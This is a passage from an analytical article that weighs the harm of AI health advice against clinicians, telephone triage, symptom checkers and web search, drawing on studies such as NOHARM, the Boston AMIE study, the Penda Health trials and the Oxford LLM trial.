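When the reviewers worked alone, at least one saw a missed opportunity in 207 consultations (10%), but both saw one in only 35 (1.7%). They arrived at the 4.3% figure after discussing the cases. The reviewers agreed that in 858 of the consultations there was no new diagnosis to get wrong. Excluding these raises the rate from 4.3% to about 7%.

The usual US figure is that 5% of adults, or about 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice* says this figure comes from combining three large observational studies. Because it is a rate per adult per year, it can't be compared directly with a rate per consultation. The same article cites an overall error rate in primary care that may be as high as 15%, and an estimate that errors harm the patient in only 0.1% of diagnoses, far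 below the English 1.6%.

Estimates for emergency departments are even more contentious. A report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality suggested that the country's emergency departments may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients, of whom 2.6 million suffer an adverse event. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, object that the report extrapolated these totals from four small studies, all done outside the United States. They started instead from patients who turned out to have an emergency. In 4.5% of 302,837 hospital admissions for ten dangerous conditions among people aged 65 and over, the patient had been to an emergency department and gone home in the previous nine days. Some of those visits would have been for unrelated problems, so Lin and colleagues subtracted the rate of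 such visits among similar people, which left 3.2%.

This average covers rates from 2.1% for spontaneous bleeding inside the skull to 15.6% for an abscess in the spine. Subarachnoid haemorrhage, the condition in the headache example, was among the eight conditions at or below 5%, far below the initial misdiagnosis rates of up to 51% in older research. But insurance claims can't confirm that the first doctor made a mistake, and they miss patients who died at home without being admitted. The average also depends on the nine-day window, and a 30-day window gives 5.3%.

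A simple comparison of death rates can mislead. Among patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, 25.3% of those a hospital had first sent home died within 30 days of admission, compared with 36.3% of the others. A more likely explanation than any benefit from being sent home is that doctors recognise the worst bleeds at once, while small bleeds are easier to miss and to survive.

The highest estimate comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had 108 physicians rate the notes of 5,666 visits. An AI tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits, which lowered the error rate by 5.5 percentage points, or 16%. The rate without the tool must therefore have been about 35% of visits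 (5.5 ÷ 0.16). The same calculation gives about 57% for treatment errors.

| Setting | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English general practice | A missed opportunity on which two GPs agreed | 4.3% of consultations |
| US outpatient care | A diagnostic error, from three studies combined | 5% of adults a year |
| US emergency departments, ages 65 and over | Being sent home in the nine days before admission for one of ten emergencies, minus unrelated visits | 3.2% of those admissions |
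| Penda Health, without the AI tool | A diagnosis that a physician scored 1 or 2 out of 5 | About 35% of visits |

Penda's clinical officers may well make more mistakes than English GPs, but the definitions of error explain at least part of the gap. Penda's raters could mark down a diagnosis for leaving out a relevant second condition, such as anaemia, and most visits had only one rater. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the diagnosis contained an error was only fair, with a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors also seldom led to a poor recovery in the short term. Among patients treated without the tool who answered a follow-up call eight days later, only 4.3% said they were not feeling better, though more than 60% of patients never answered.

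Telephone nurses are the clinicians the woman with the headache would most likely have reached, and researchers have studied them in two main ways. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) had people pose as patients and call 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres. They compared the questions staff asked and the care they advised with standards agreed beforehand. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) assessed recordings of real calls handled by Danish nurses, GPs and other physicians. Researchers know the right answer to a posed call, but the caller is following a script. Real calls avoid that problem, though researchers can't tell from the recording alone what was wrong with the caller.

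Fraser and colleagues note that 15% of Ada's triage advice was unsafe in their earlier study, a rate similar to or lower than those in several studies of nurse triage. Other studies, such as the smartphone app study with 126 people, can't compare error rates because they use the nurse's decision as the reference standard. This assumes the nurse is never wrong, so it counts the app as wrong even when the nurse made the mistake.

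The 3.2% for emergency departments can't fairly be compared with the 52% of emergencies that ChatGPT Health under-triaged. The hospital doctors could examine and test their patients, the 52% comes from four vignettes about two illnesses, and neither illness is among the ten that Lin and colleagues studied. Doctors also accept that they will miss some cases. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies of heart attacks and blood clots in the lung that treated a miss rate below 2% as acceptable, because looking for the remaining cases would harm other patients through needless tests. A vignette study that counts every missed emergency as a failure applies a stricter standard.

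### AI and physicians on the same consultations

*First, do NOHARM* compares AI systems, physicians and inaction on the same set of cases. The July 2026 version of the benchmark has 100 core cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and 1,000 variants that change irrelevant details. The core cases come from real requests that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, with details altered to protect the patients.

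For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital. There were 4,249 actions across all the cases. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action on a scale from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe. An AI judge checks which of the actions appear in a model's answer, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

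Across 20 notable language models and four AI tools built for clinicians, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing, which served as a reference, had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

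In one example, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, bringing in her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs. The researchers present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, and its main fault is an error of commission.

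Most severe errors were omissions. An answer that omits a vital test leaves the patient worse off than if a specialist had ordered it, but no worse off than if they had done nothing, unless the answer reassures someone who would otherwise have kept looking for help. This is why the same systems can have potential for severe harm in up to a quarter of cases and still score 12 to 34 percentage points better than doing nothing.

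The AI judge also counts more omissions than a doctor would. It often marks an action as missing when the answer only implies it, and many omissions concern counselling and follow-up. A physician reading the answer would fill in such gaps automatically, but a patient might not, so the strict scoring may be more accurate for advice to the public.

The same paper includes a randomised study of 101 US physicians, who each wrote management plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The researchers gave credit for appropriate actions and penalised omissions and inappropriate actions, with the most weight on severe errors. Physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions where they were allowed to use AI than when it was forbidden, but physicians with AI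 help still scored below many AI systems working alone.

The chat transcripts suggest a reason. Physicians who used the chatbot exchanged fewer than two messages per case on average, and they often left out appropriate recommendations it had made. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so the physicians had contributed something the model missed.

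This is good evidence that leading AI systems produce more complete plans than a generalist physician given the same written facts, but weaker evidence that the AI systems would do less harm. The physicians' results are on the combined score, so they can't be compared with the 2.9% and the 37%. The cases also put generalists at a disadvantage, because each began with a generalist who was unsure enough to ask a specialist. In practice, that doctor would have had the specialist's reply, which is one of the main protections a working clinician can offer.

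The biggest limitation for judging AI health advice is that the cases came from doctors, not patients. A physician had already seen each patient, picked out the relevant facts and framed a question, and the researchers added details where a case was unclear. A patient at home might write that they felt awful after their treatment, without naming the drug or calling what happened a "grade 3 infusion reaction".

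### Real patients in Boston

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that takes a medical history from the patient, asks follow-up questions and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 adults who had urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit, while a physician watched the conversation live and could stop it.

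The supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations for safety. They stepped in with a comment three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could be as high as 3%, which would be a lot for a service with millions of users.

Eight weeks later, a panel of physicians reviewed the patients' charts to establish the final diagnosis for the 98 who had kept their appointments. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and at the top of the list in 56%. Other physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who had seen the patients, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans.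 The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

This is close to a comparison with clinicians at work, and the result is impressive for an AI that couldn't physically examine the patients. But the clinicians' judgements weren't independent of AMIE's, because they received its transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the visit. Only 16 of the 60 who completed a survey said they had had no chance to read them. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement, often that of the same clinician AMIE was being compared with. Nobody followed AMIE's plans, so the study can't show what would have happened to patients who did.

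The patients were also at lower risk than the general public. Clinic staff had decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. All of them spoke English as their main language, had a computer and were about to see a clinician. If AMIE missed something, the supervising physician could correct it within minutes and the clinician within days. A person who asks a chatbot instead of making an appointment has neither safeguard.

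### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

In the Boston study and in the benchmark, experts judged plans on paper. A study at Penda Health by Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI or Penda, provides a rare test of whether better ratings lead to better health. Penda's tool, AI Consult, advises clinicians, not patients. It runs in the background while a clinical officer types up the visit, and shows a red alert if it detects a serious problem. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

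Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed this up with a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and tracked treatment failure over the next 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group. These raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial found no clear benefit, and its results make a large one unlikely.

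Yet the experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits gave better marks to the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans. Several things could explain why the two results differ. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, and two weeks is too short to reveal the effects of problems such as untreated high blood pressure. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, they followed it fully in 195 cases and not at all in 232. Penda's standards were already high for the region, which left less room for improvement. A difference in expert ratings between an AI system and clinicians may therefore not mean a similar difference in patient outcomes, including harm.

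In the trial at Penda, the expert panel judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician could reject such advice before it reached the patient, but a member of the public who gets a bad answer from a chatbot has to recognise it alone.

In practice, clinicians also have ways to catch their own mistakes, though these often fail. In the English study, problems with following up and tracking results contributed to 43 of the 89 missed opportunities. Accountability also gives doctors a reason to do better, and Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues note that diagnostic errors account for 63% of malpractice claims against British GPs. At Penda, any staff member can file a safety report, and the clinical quality team reviews each one. Vignettes and expert ratings don't capture the value of these safeguards, and none of the studies described here measures how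 much harm they prevent.

### Clinicians who use AI

The clinician baseline is also changing, because many clinicians now use AI. *First, do NOHARM* cites a survey in which 66% of American physicians said they used it. That figure includes software that writes up notes, so it overstates how many ask an AI for a diagnosis. According to an industry estimate, physicians who had used a clinical AI tool treated more than 100 million Americans in 2025.

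If AI makes clinicians safer, a chatbot's advice becomes more harmful relative to theirs, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. In the invented example of 1,000 people with sudden headaches, AI advice led to 30 bad outcomes and a clinician's advice to 20, a difference of 10. AI help prevented 16% of diagnostic errors at Penda. If it also prevented 16% of the clinicians' bad outcomes in this example, their total would fall to about 17 and the difference would grow to 13. The Penda trial does not establish that outcomes would improve that much. Clinicians could also become less safe, since Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools may erode their skills.

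A case at Penda shows how AI can help a trained clinician. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited AI Consult, which double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A parent using the same software alone would have lacked a stethoscope and the training to interpret the sound.

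AI can also repeat a clinician's mistakes. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 difficult published cases, either alone or with a clinician's reasoning attached. When the reasoning was expert and included the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. When the reasoning left out the right diagnosis, the models listed it less often, by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Some newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, hardly changed. A doctor who enters a wrong diagnosis may therefore see the model repeat it and mistake that for an independent second opinion.

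All this makes "a clinician without AI" a less realistic alternative each year. In the randomised study of 101 physicians, the condition closest to current practice is probably the one in which they could use any resources they liked. Some used chatbots or clinical AI products and others didn't, so a patient who sees a doctor instead of asking a chatbot may still get advice informed by one.

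## Is AI advice more harmful than a symptom checker's?

A symptom checker is the most like a chatbot of the four main alternatives to AI health advice. It is usually free, works at any hour and can't examine anyone. In the studies so far, LLMs have chosen the right level of care about as often as the average checker. But checkers differ so widely that a chatbot can look safer or more dangerous depending on which one it is compared with. None of these studies followed users of each to see which group came to more harm.

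### How a symptom checker works

A typical checker asks questions and looks up the advice that matches the answers. Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, describe one that most Swedish regions offer alongside their telephone helpline. Nurses on the helpline follow a national triage protocol of more than 180 symptom guides, which the checker's designers turned into questionnaires. The user picks a main complaint, and each answer determines the next question. Someone who has trouble breathing, for example, has to say whether it happens at rest, while walking or only during exercise. At the end, the software gives one of five urgency levels, from immediate assessment to self-care.

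A symptom checker gives the same advice whenever it gets the same answers, and it always asks the questions its rules require. An LLM writes a new reply each time and, as the *CARE-BENCH* results showed, often fails to ask for missing information. But a gap in a checker's rules affects every user whose case falls into it. Ilicki and colleagues found two cases that the Swedish checker got wrong almost every time because it didn't ask an important question.

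The designers also decide how cautious the advice should be. Under the Swedish protocol, a child who is unusually thirsty or urinating a lot, both possible signs of diabetes, needs assessment within a few hours. The checker's designers relaxed this to 24 hours for children with no vomiting, confusion, weight loss or other warning signs.

Makers more often lean towards caution, probably because people will blame the company if its checker misses a heart attack, while the patient and the health service pay for a needless appointment. One maker told Pulse that user safety had been its top design priority. All eight checkers in *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* carried a disclaimer that they were "not designed to provide medical diagnosis, advice, or treatment". A company that takes this position has a good reason to send doubtful cases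 to a doctor.

*Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 27 studies and found that automated triage tended to be more risk-averse than health professionals. When Pulse had GPs try several apps, some of the apps advised calling an ambulance for a cough with a bruised rib.

### Three audits

For *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) entered 45 vignettes into 23 free checkers, an audit that later studies copied. The triage advice was right 57% of the time overall, but accuracy fell from 80% for emergencies to 55% for non-emergencies and only 33% for self-care cases. Individual checkers were right between 33% and 78% of the time.

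People described these results very differently. Harvard Medical School's *Harvard researchers tested 23 online symptom checkers* called the checkers "astonishingly inaccurate". According to Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015), they were often wrong but roughly as good as telephone triage lines, and better than searching the web. The first description compares the checkers with a perfect answer, and the second with what people might use instead. Wyatt (2015), in *Fifty million people use computerised self triage*, an editorial published with the audit, suggested that some doctors might recommend checkers to people who can't easily reach a clinician, such as passengers on a plane or workers on an oil rig.

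In *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions*, Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues (2020) tested eight apps and seven GPs on 200 vignettes. A doctor played the patient in phone calls to the GPs, and other doctors entered the same cases into the apps. On average, 97.0% of the GPs' advice was safe. Among the seven apps that gave overall advice on urgency, the share of safe advice ranged from 80.0% for Buoy to 97.8% for Symptomate, with Ada at 97.0%.

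The best checkers matched the GPs on this measure, but it is lenient. It uses six levels of urgency and accepts advice one level too low, so telling someone who needs an emergency department to see a GP within four hours counts as safe. It also leaves out vignettes for which an app gave no advice. Symptomate suggested possible conditions for only 61.5% of the vignettes and Babylon for 51.5%, while Ada did so for 99.0%. Ada's maker funded the study and employed most of the researchers, including two who helped write the vignettes, so its good result needs independent confirmation.

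*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2015 audit, testing the same 45 vignettes on 22 checkers available in 2020. Median accuracy barely changed, from 59.1% in 2015 to 55.8% in 2020, but the ratio of over-triage to under-triage errors fell from 2.82 to 1.11. These ratios and the table below leave out checkers that never recommended self-care.

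| | 2015 (11 checkers) | 2020 (17 checkers) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies given less urgent advice | 21% | 43% |
| Non-emergencies sent to emergency care | 32% | 13% |
| Self-care cases sent to emergency care | 18% | 3% |
| Self-care cases told to stay at home | 46% | 46% |

We can apply these rates to the 1,000 invented askers (20 emergencies, 280 non-emergencies and 700 self-care cases). If everyone followed the advice, the 2015 checkers would miss about 4 emergencies and send about 216 people to emergency care needlessly. The 2020 checkers would miss 8 or 9 and send about 57, or about 37 fewer needless trips for each extra missed emergency. Anyone who thinks a missed emergency does more harm than 37 needless trips should prefer the 2015 checkers, even though the two sets are about equally accurate. A chatbot that missed 30% of emergencies would miss more than the 2015 checkers but fewer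 than the 2020 ones, so how safe it looked would depend on which set it was compared with.

The change may be due more to which checkers were available than to how they were designed. Only eight appeared in both audits, and five of those became more accurate. The vignettes had also been public for years, so makers could have tuned their software to them. If they did, the 2020 checkers would do worse on new cases.

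Schmieding and colleagues also found that symptom checkers often identified the illness but got its urgency wrong. When a checker listed the right diagnosis first, its triage advice was still wrong 38% of the time. ChatGPT Health made the same kind of mistake with diabetic ketoacidosis.

### Checkers and early language models

The broadest comparison comes from Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of 19 studies. The accuracy of individual checkers ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%. LLMs ranged from 57.8% to 76.0%, and the averages for groups of laypeople from 47.3% to 62.4%. The LLMs were therefore never as bad as the worst checkers or as good as the best. Their average accuracy at each level of urgency was less even:

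| Level of care needed | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

LLMs did well on non-emergencies and very badly on self-care cases because they told almost everyone to see a professional. An LLM of that period would therefore have caused more needless appointments than a symptom checker. It might also have missed more emergencies, but the accuracy ranges for emergencies overlap too much to be sure, at 50% to 87% for LLMs and 57% to 100% for checkers.

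Kopka and colleagues judged 17 of the 19 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias, mostly because researchers had used clear-cut invented cases instead of the vaguer complaints people bring in practice. Only two of the studies tested checkers and LLMs on the same cases, so some of the differences in the table may come from differences between the cases. The LLM figures come from a handful of studies, with only two for self-care, and from early models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

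### Newer models

In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* (2026), Kopka and Feufel tested ten newer OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. They used 45 questions that real people had posted on an "ask the doctor" website, and asked each model every question ten times. A panel of two physicians had classed 2 of the cases as emergencies, 30 as non-emergencies and 13 as self-care.

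With a plain prompt, the models were right 63.3% of the time on average. They recognised both emergencies every time and got 82.5% of the non-emergencies right, but only 13.4% of the self-care cases. GPT-5.2, the newest model, was among the worst on self-care. Its Instant version got none of these cases right, and its Thinking version, which reasons before it answers, got less than 1% right. A prompt that told the models to compare each case with familiar ones raised the average for self-care to 29.8%, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.2. Across all the prompts in the study, 88% of the errors were too cautious.

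Telling all 45 people to see a doctor would have been right 67% of the time, better than the models' average, but it would have missed both emergencies. The models' caution probably leads to needless visits. It is harder to tell from two cases whether that caution protects people with emergencies, and ChatGPT Health's answers about worsening asthma show that a generally cautious chatbot can still recommend less urgent care than someone needs.

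Kopka and Feufel did not test any symptom checkers alongside the models. Kopka's group had tested 12 checkers on the same 45 cases before GPT-5.2 existed, and OpenAI has since replaced that model. No published study appears to test current checkers and the leading models of late 2026 on the same cases. It is plausible that today's chatbots are safer than today's checkers, given how much LLMs have improved at other medical tasks, but this is still a guess.

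### How the choice of cases builds in a baseline

The mix of cases can determine which source of advice is more accurate overall. The next table applies the review's average accuracy at each level of urgency to three mixes. One has equal numbers of emergencies, non-emergencies and self-care cases, as in the 2015 audit. The other two match the proportions in the 45 real questions and among the 1,000 invented askers.

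| Mix of cases | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 62% | 57% | 58% |
| 45 real questions | 62% | 69% | 61% |
| 1,000 invented askers | 50% | 35% | 46% |

LLMs rank first with the real questions, most of which called for an ordinary appointment, and last with the other two mixes. Because the underlying rates come from different studies, the table can't show which source is the most accurate. It does show that a researcher could reverse the ranking by changing the mix of questions, even if every answer stayed the same.

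Choosing cases by what happened to the patient can have an even stronger effect, because it can determine the alternative's score before the test begins. Ilicki and colleagues tested the Swedish checker on real cases in which telephone triage had gone wrong. Swedish healthcare providers must report events that seriously harmed a patient or could have, and the researchers collected 146 reports about triage and advice from 2010 to 2021. They turned 69 into vignettes, and seven physicians entered each one into the checker. In the runs the researchers kept, the checker chose the right level of urgency 91% of the time, and the right level or a higher one 94% of the time.

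The researchers picked these cases because human triage had failed, so the nurses' score was zero from the start and the checker could only match or beat it. The result therefore doesn't show that the checker is safer than the nurses. Suppose that nurses take 10,000 calls and get 100 wrong, and that a checker would get 91 of those 100 right. It would still make more mistakes than the nurses overall if it got more than 91 of the other 9,900 calls wrong, an error rate of about 0.9%. With an error rate of 5% on those calls, it would make 504 mistakes in total. The study contains no calls that nurses handled correctly, so we can't use it to estimate the checker's error rate on them. Choosing only cases that a checker had got wrong would bias the comparison against the checker in the same way.

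Other choices also helped the checker. In about three-quarters of the runs the right answer was immediate care, so advising immediate care every time would have scored 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety. The reference standard was the national protocol, which is also the source of the checker's rules, so the 91% largely measures how faithfully the software reproduces that protocol. Before testing, the researchers removed 77 of the 146 cases, mostly because the reports lacked detail but also because some patients had extremely unusual symptoms. They then discarded 93 of the 483 runs, most often because the physician had added or left out a symptom. The checker's advice in those runs suited the symptoms entered, but patients at home will make the same kinds of mistake and will still receive the resulting advice. Some of the researchers also work for Platform24, a Swedish digital health company.

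The study suggests that the right questions could have prevented many of these failures. Ilicki and colleagues cite earlier research on malpractice claims against the same helpline, which found that errors came mainly from staff not following the protocol and not listening to the caller. Software always follows its own rules, but it can't hear that a caller is struggling for breath.

### Which symptom checker?

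Symptom checkers vary so much that saying a chatbot is better than "a symptom checker" doesn't mean much. In the review by Kopka and colleagues, NHS 111 online, the English health service's checker, had an average accuracy of 66.1% across studies, and K Health had 21.5%. An LLM that scored 63.3%, the average for the ten OpenAI models, would be slightly less accurate than NHS 111 online and far more accurate than K Health. This comparison is rough because the scores come from different cases.

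Even a single checker can have very different scores. Symptomate's accuracy ranged from 11.5% in one study, by Gilbert and colleagues, to 77.8% in another. Yet 97.8% of its advice in the Gilbert study was safe, because advice could be safe on that lenient measure without being an exact match. A company could truthfully claim that its chatbot was far more accurate than Symptomate was in that study, and Symptomate's maker could reply that the checker's advice was as safe as a GP's.

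The relevant comparison for judging harm is the symptom checker a person would otherwise have used. In England that may well be NHS 111 online, so an English user learns little from a chatbot's advantage over the average of 20 apps. Someone who would pick an app more or less at random could end up with one of the worst. For that person, the narrower range of LLM scores is itself an advantage, if it extends beyond the few early models researchers have compared.

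Some people can't get an answer from a symptom checker. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, some apps excluded pregnant women or young children, and others didn't recognise the main symptom. A chatbot will nearly always respond, which may be better or worse than a refusal, depending on where the person would turn next.

The two kinds of tool are also becoming harder to tell apart. Some checkers already use statistical models or machine learning instead of fixed rules, and many makers don't disclose how their software works. Kopka and colleagues expect some checkers to become front ends for LLMs, and some LLM applications to adopt checkers' fixed rules. A person who chooses a symptom checker over a chatbot may then get advice from the same model.

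## Is AI advice more harmful than a web search?

Search engines are the most familiar alternative to a chatbot. Mendel and colleagues surveyed 2,002 American adults in February 2024 (*Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, 2025). About 96% had used a search engine for health questions, and 32% had used an LLM.

Chatbots usually give more accurate answers than the pages a search engine finds. But in a large British trial, people who used a chatbot were worse at naming a possible cause of the symptoms than people who used their usual sources, and about as good at choosing the right level of care. Both comparisons are getting harder to interpret because Google now puts an AI-written answer above its search results.

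### What searching changes

Web search is a useful baseline only if we know how it affects people's decisions. *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) reports a study of this from April 2019, before LLM chatbots were in general use. The researchers gave each of 5,000 US adults one of 48 short vignettes and asked them to imagine it was happening to a close relative. The participants listed up to three possible diagnoses and chose a level of care. They then searched the internet however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

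The share of people who listed the correct diagnosis rose from 49.8% before a web search to 54.0% after it. The share who chose the right level of care was 74.5% before and 74.1% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Anxiety did not change.

After searching, 311 people corrected a wrong decision about care, and 329 abandoned a right one. A study that counted only right answers would have found 18 fewer among 5,000 people and missed the other changes. Levine and Mehrotra could count both groups because the same people answered before and after searching.

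Answering twice may also have made searching look less influential than it is. About 87% of participants kept their original triage decision, perhaps because they had just committed to it. Someone who searches before forming an opinion might be easier to sway. The triage scoring was also lenient. "Call 911" and "see a doctor within a day" counted as the same answer, because the physicians who checked the vignettes did not always agree on which was right. The woman with the sudden headache could have planned to see a doctor the next day and still been scored as correct.

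If searching the web leaves people's decisions about care roughly as they were, a chatbot can match it just by not making those decisions worse.

### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on how well people do with each source is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Each of three groups had to use a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers). The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's (NHS).

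Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a subarachnoid haemorrhage, gallstones and a common cold. They all agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that someone in each scenario ought to consider. Most participants worked through two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care and named the conditions that influenced their choice.

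The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

The control group had 1.76 times the LLM users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the LLM users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions. The trial found no significant difference between the control group and any of the LLM groups in judging the level of care needed. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

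A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a small difference. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is five to six percentage points. One of these models could therefore have led to a few more or a few fewer wrong decisions per 100 people than ordinary sources did, without the trial detecting it.

### Where the right answers got lost

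The conversations show how a model that knew the answer could leave its user without it.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Much of the drop between the first two rows comes from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out key facts. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to the model's questions. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

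Two participants with the haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but only the person told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly. Both should have received that advice, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck is alarming enough even without that detail.

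The models made other mistakes that had little to do with missing facts. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message where they hardly mattered. Another gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

The drop between the last two rows of the table comes from conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer. This happened in at least a third of conversations. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 39% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

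The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed many conditions would have had more chances to match one on the list.

People with ordinary sources may have done better at naming a condition because they could check all their symptoms against a list. A web page about headaches, for example, lists warning signs that the reader might not think to mention to a chatbot. A chatbot can use only the symptoms the user reports, so if the user leaves some out, its answer may not account for them. The trial didn't test this explanation.

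Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than real people. Their scores on each scenario only weakly predicted real people's scores for choosing care, and didn't predict real people's scores for naming conditions. Tests that use simulated patients may therefore miss the failures that matter most in practice.

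### One trial, several verdicts

The Oxford data can support very different headlines. The control group's figures in this table are estimates based on the published odds ratio and the trial's overall accuracy.

| What counts as the AI | Baseline | Naming a relevant condition | Choosing the right level of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Perfect answer | Wrong in 5% of cases | Wrong in 44% |
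| Person using a model | Perfect answer | Wrong in more than 65% | Wrong in more than 55% |
| Model alone | Control group | Much better (95% against about 47%) | Better (56% against about 43%) |
| Person using a model | Control group | Worse (under 34.5% against about 47%) | No clear difference |

A company could correctly say that its model is twice as good as the public at working out what is wrong, but this compares the public with the model alone, without a user. A critic could also correctly say that people who use chatbots get the level of care wrong more than half the time, while leaving out that the control group did too.

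The last row is the most useful for judging harm to the public, because it includes both the user and the control group. In that row, the choice of care affects harm more directly than the name of the condition does. A man with a burst aneurysm who goes to hospital thinking he has meningitis will get a scan anyway. The control group's advantage in naming conditions still has some value, because the right name could help someone explain the problem to a doctor or search for more information.

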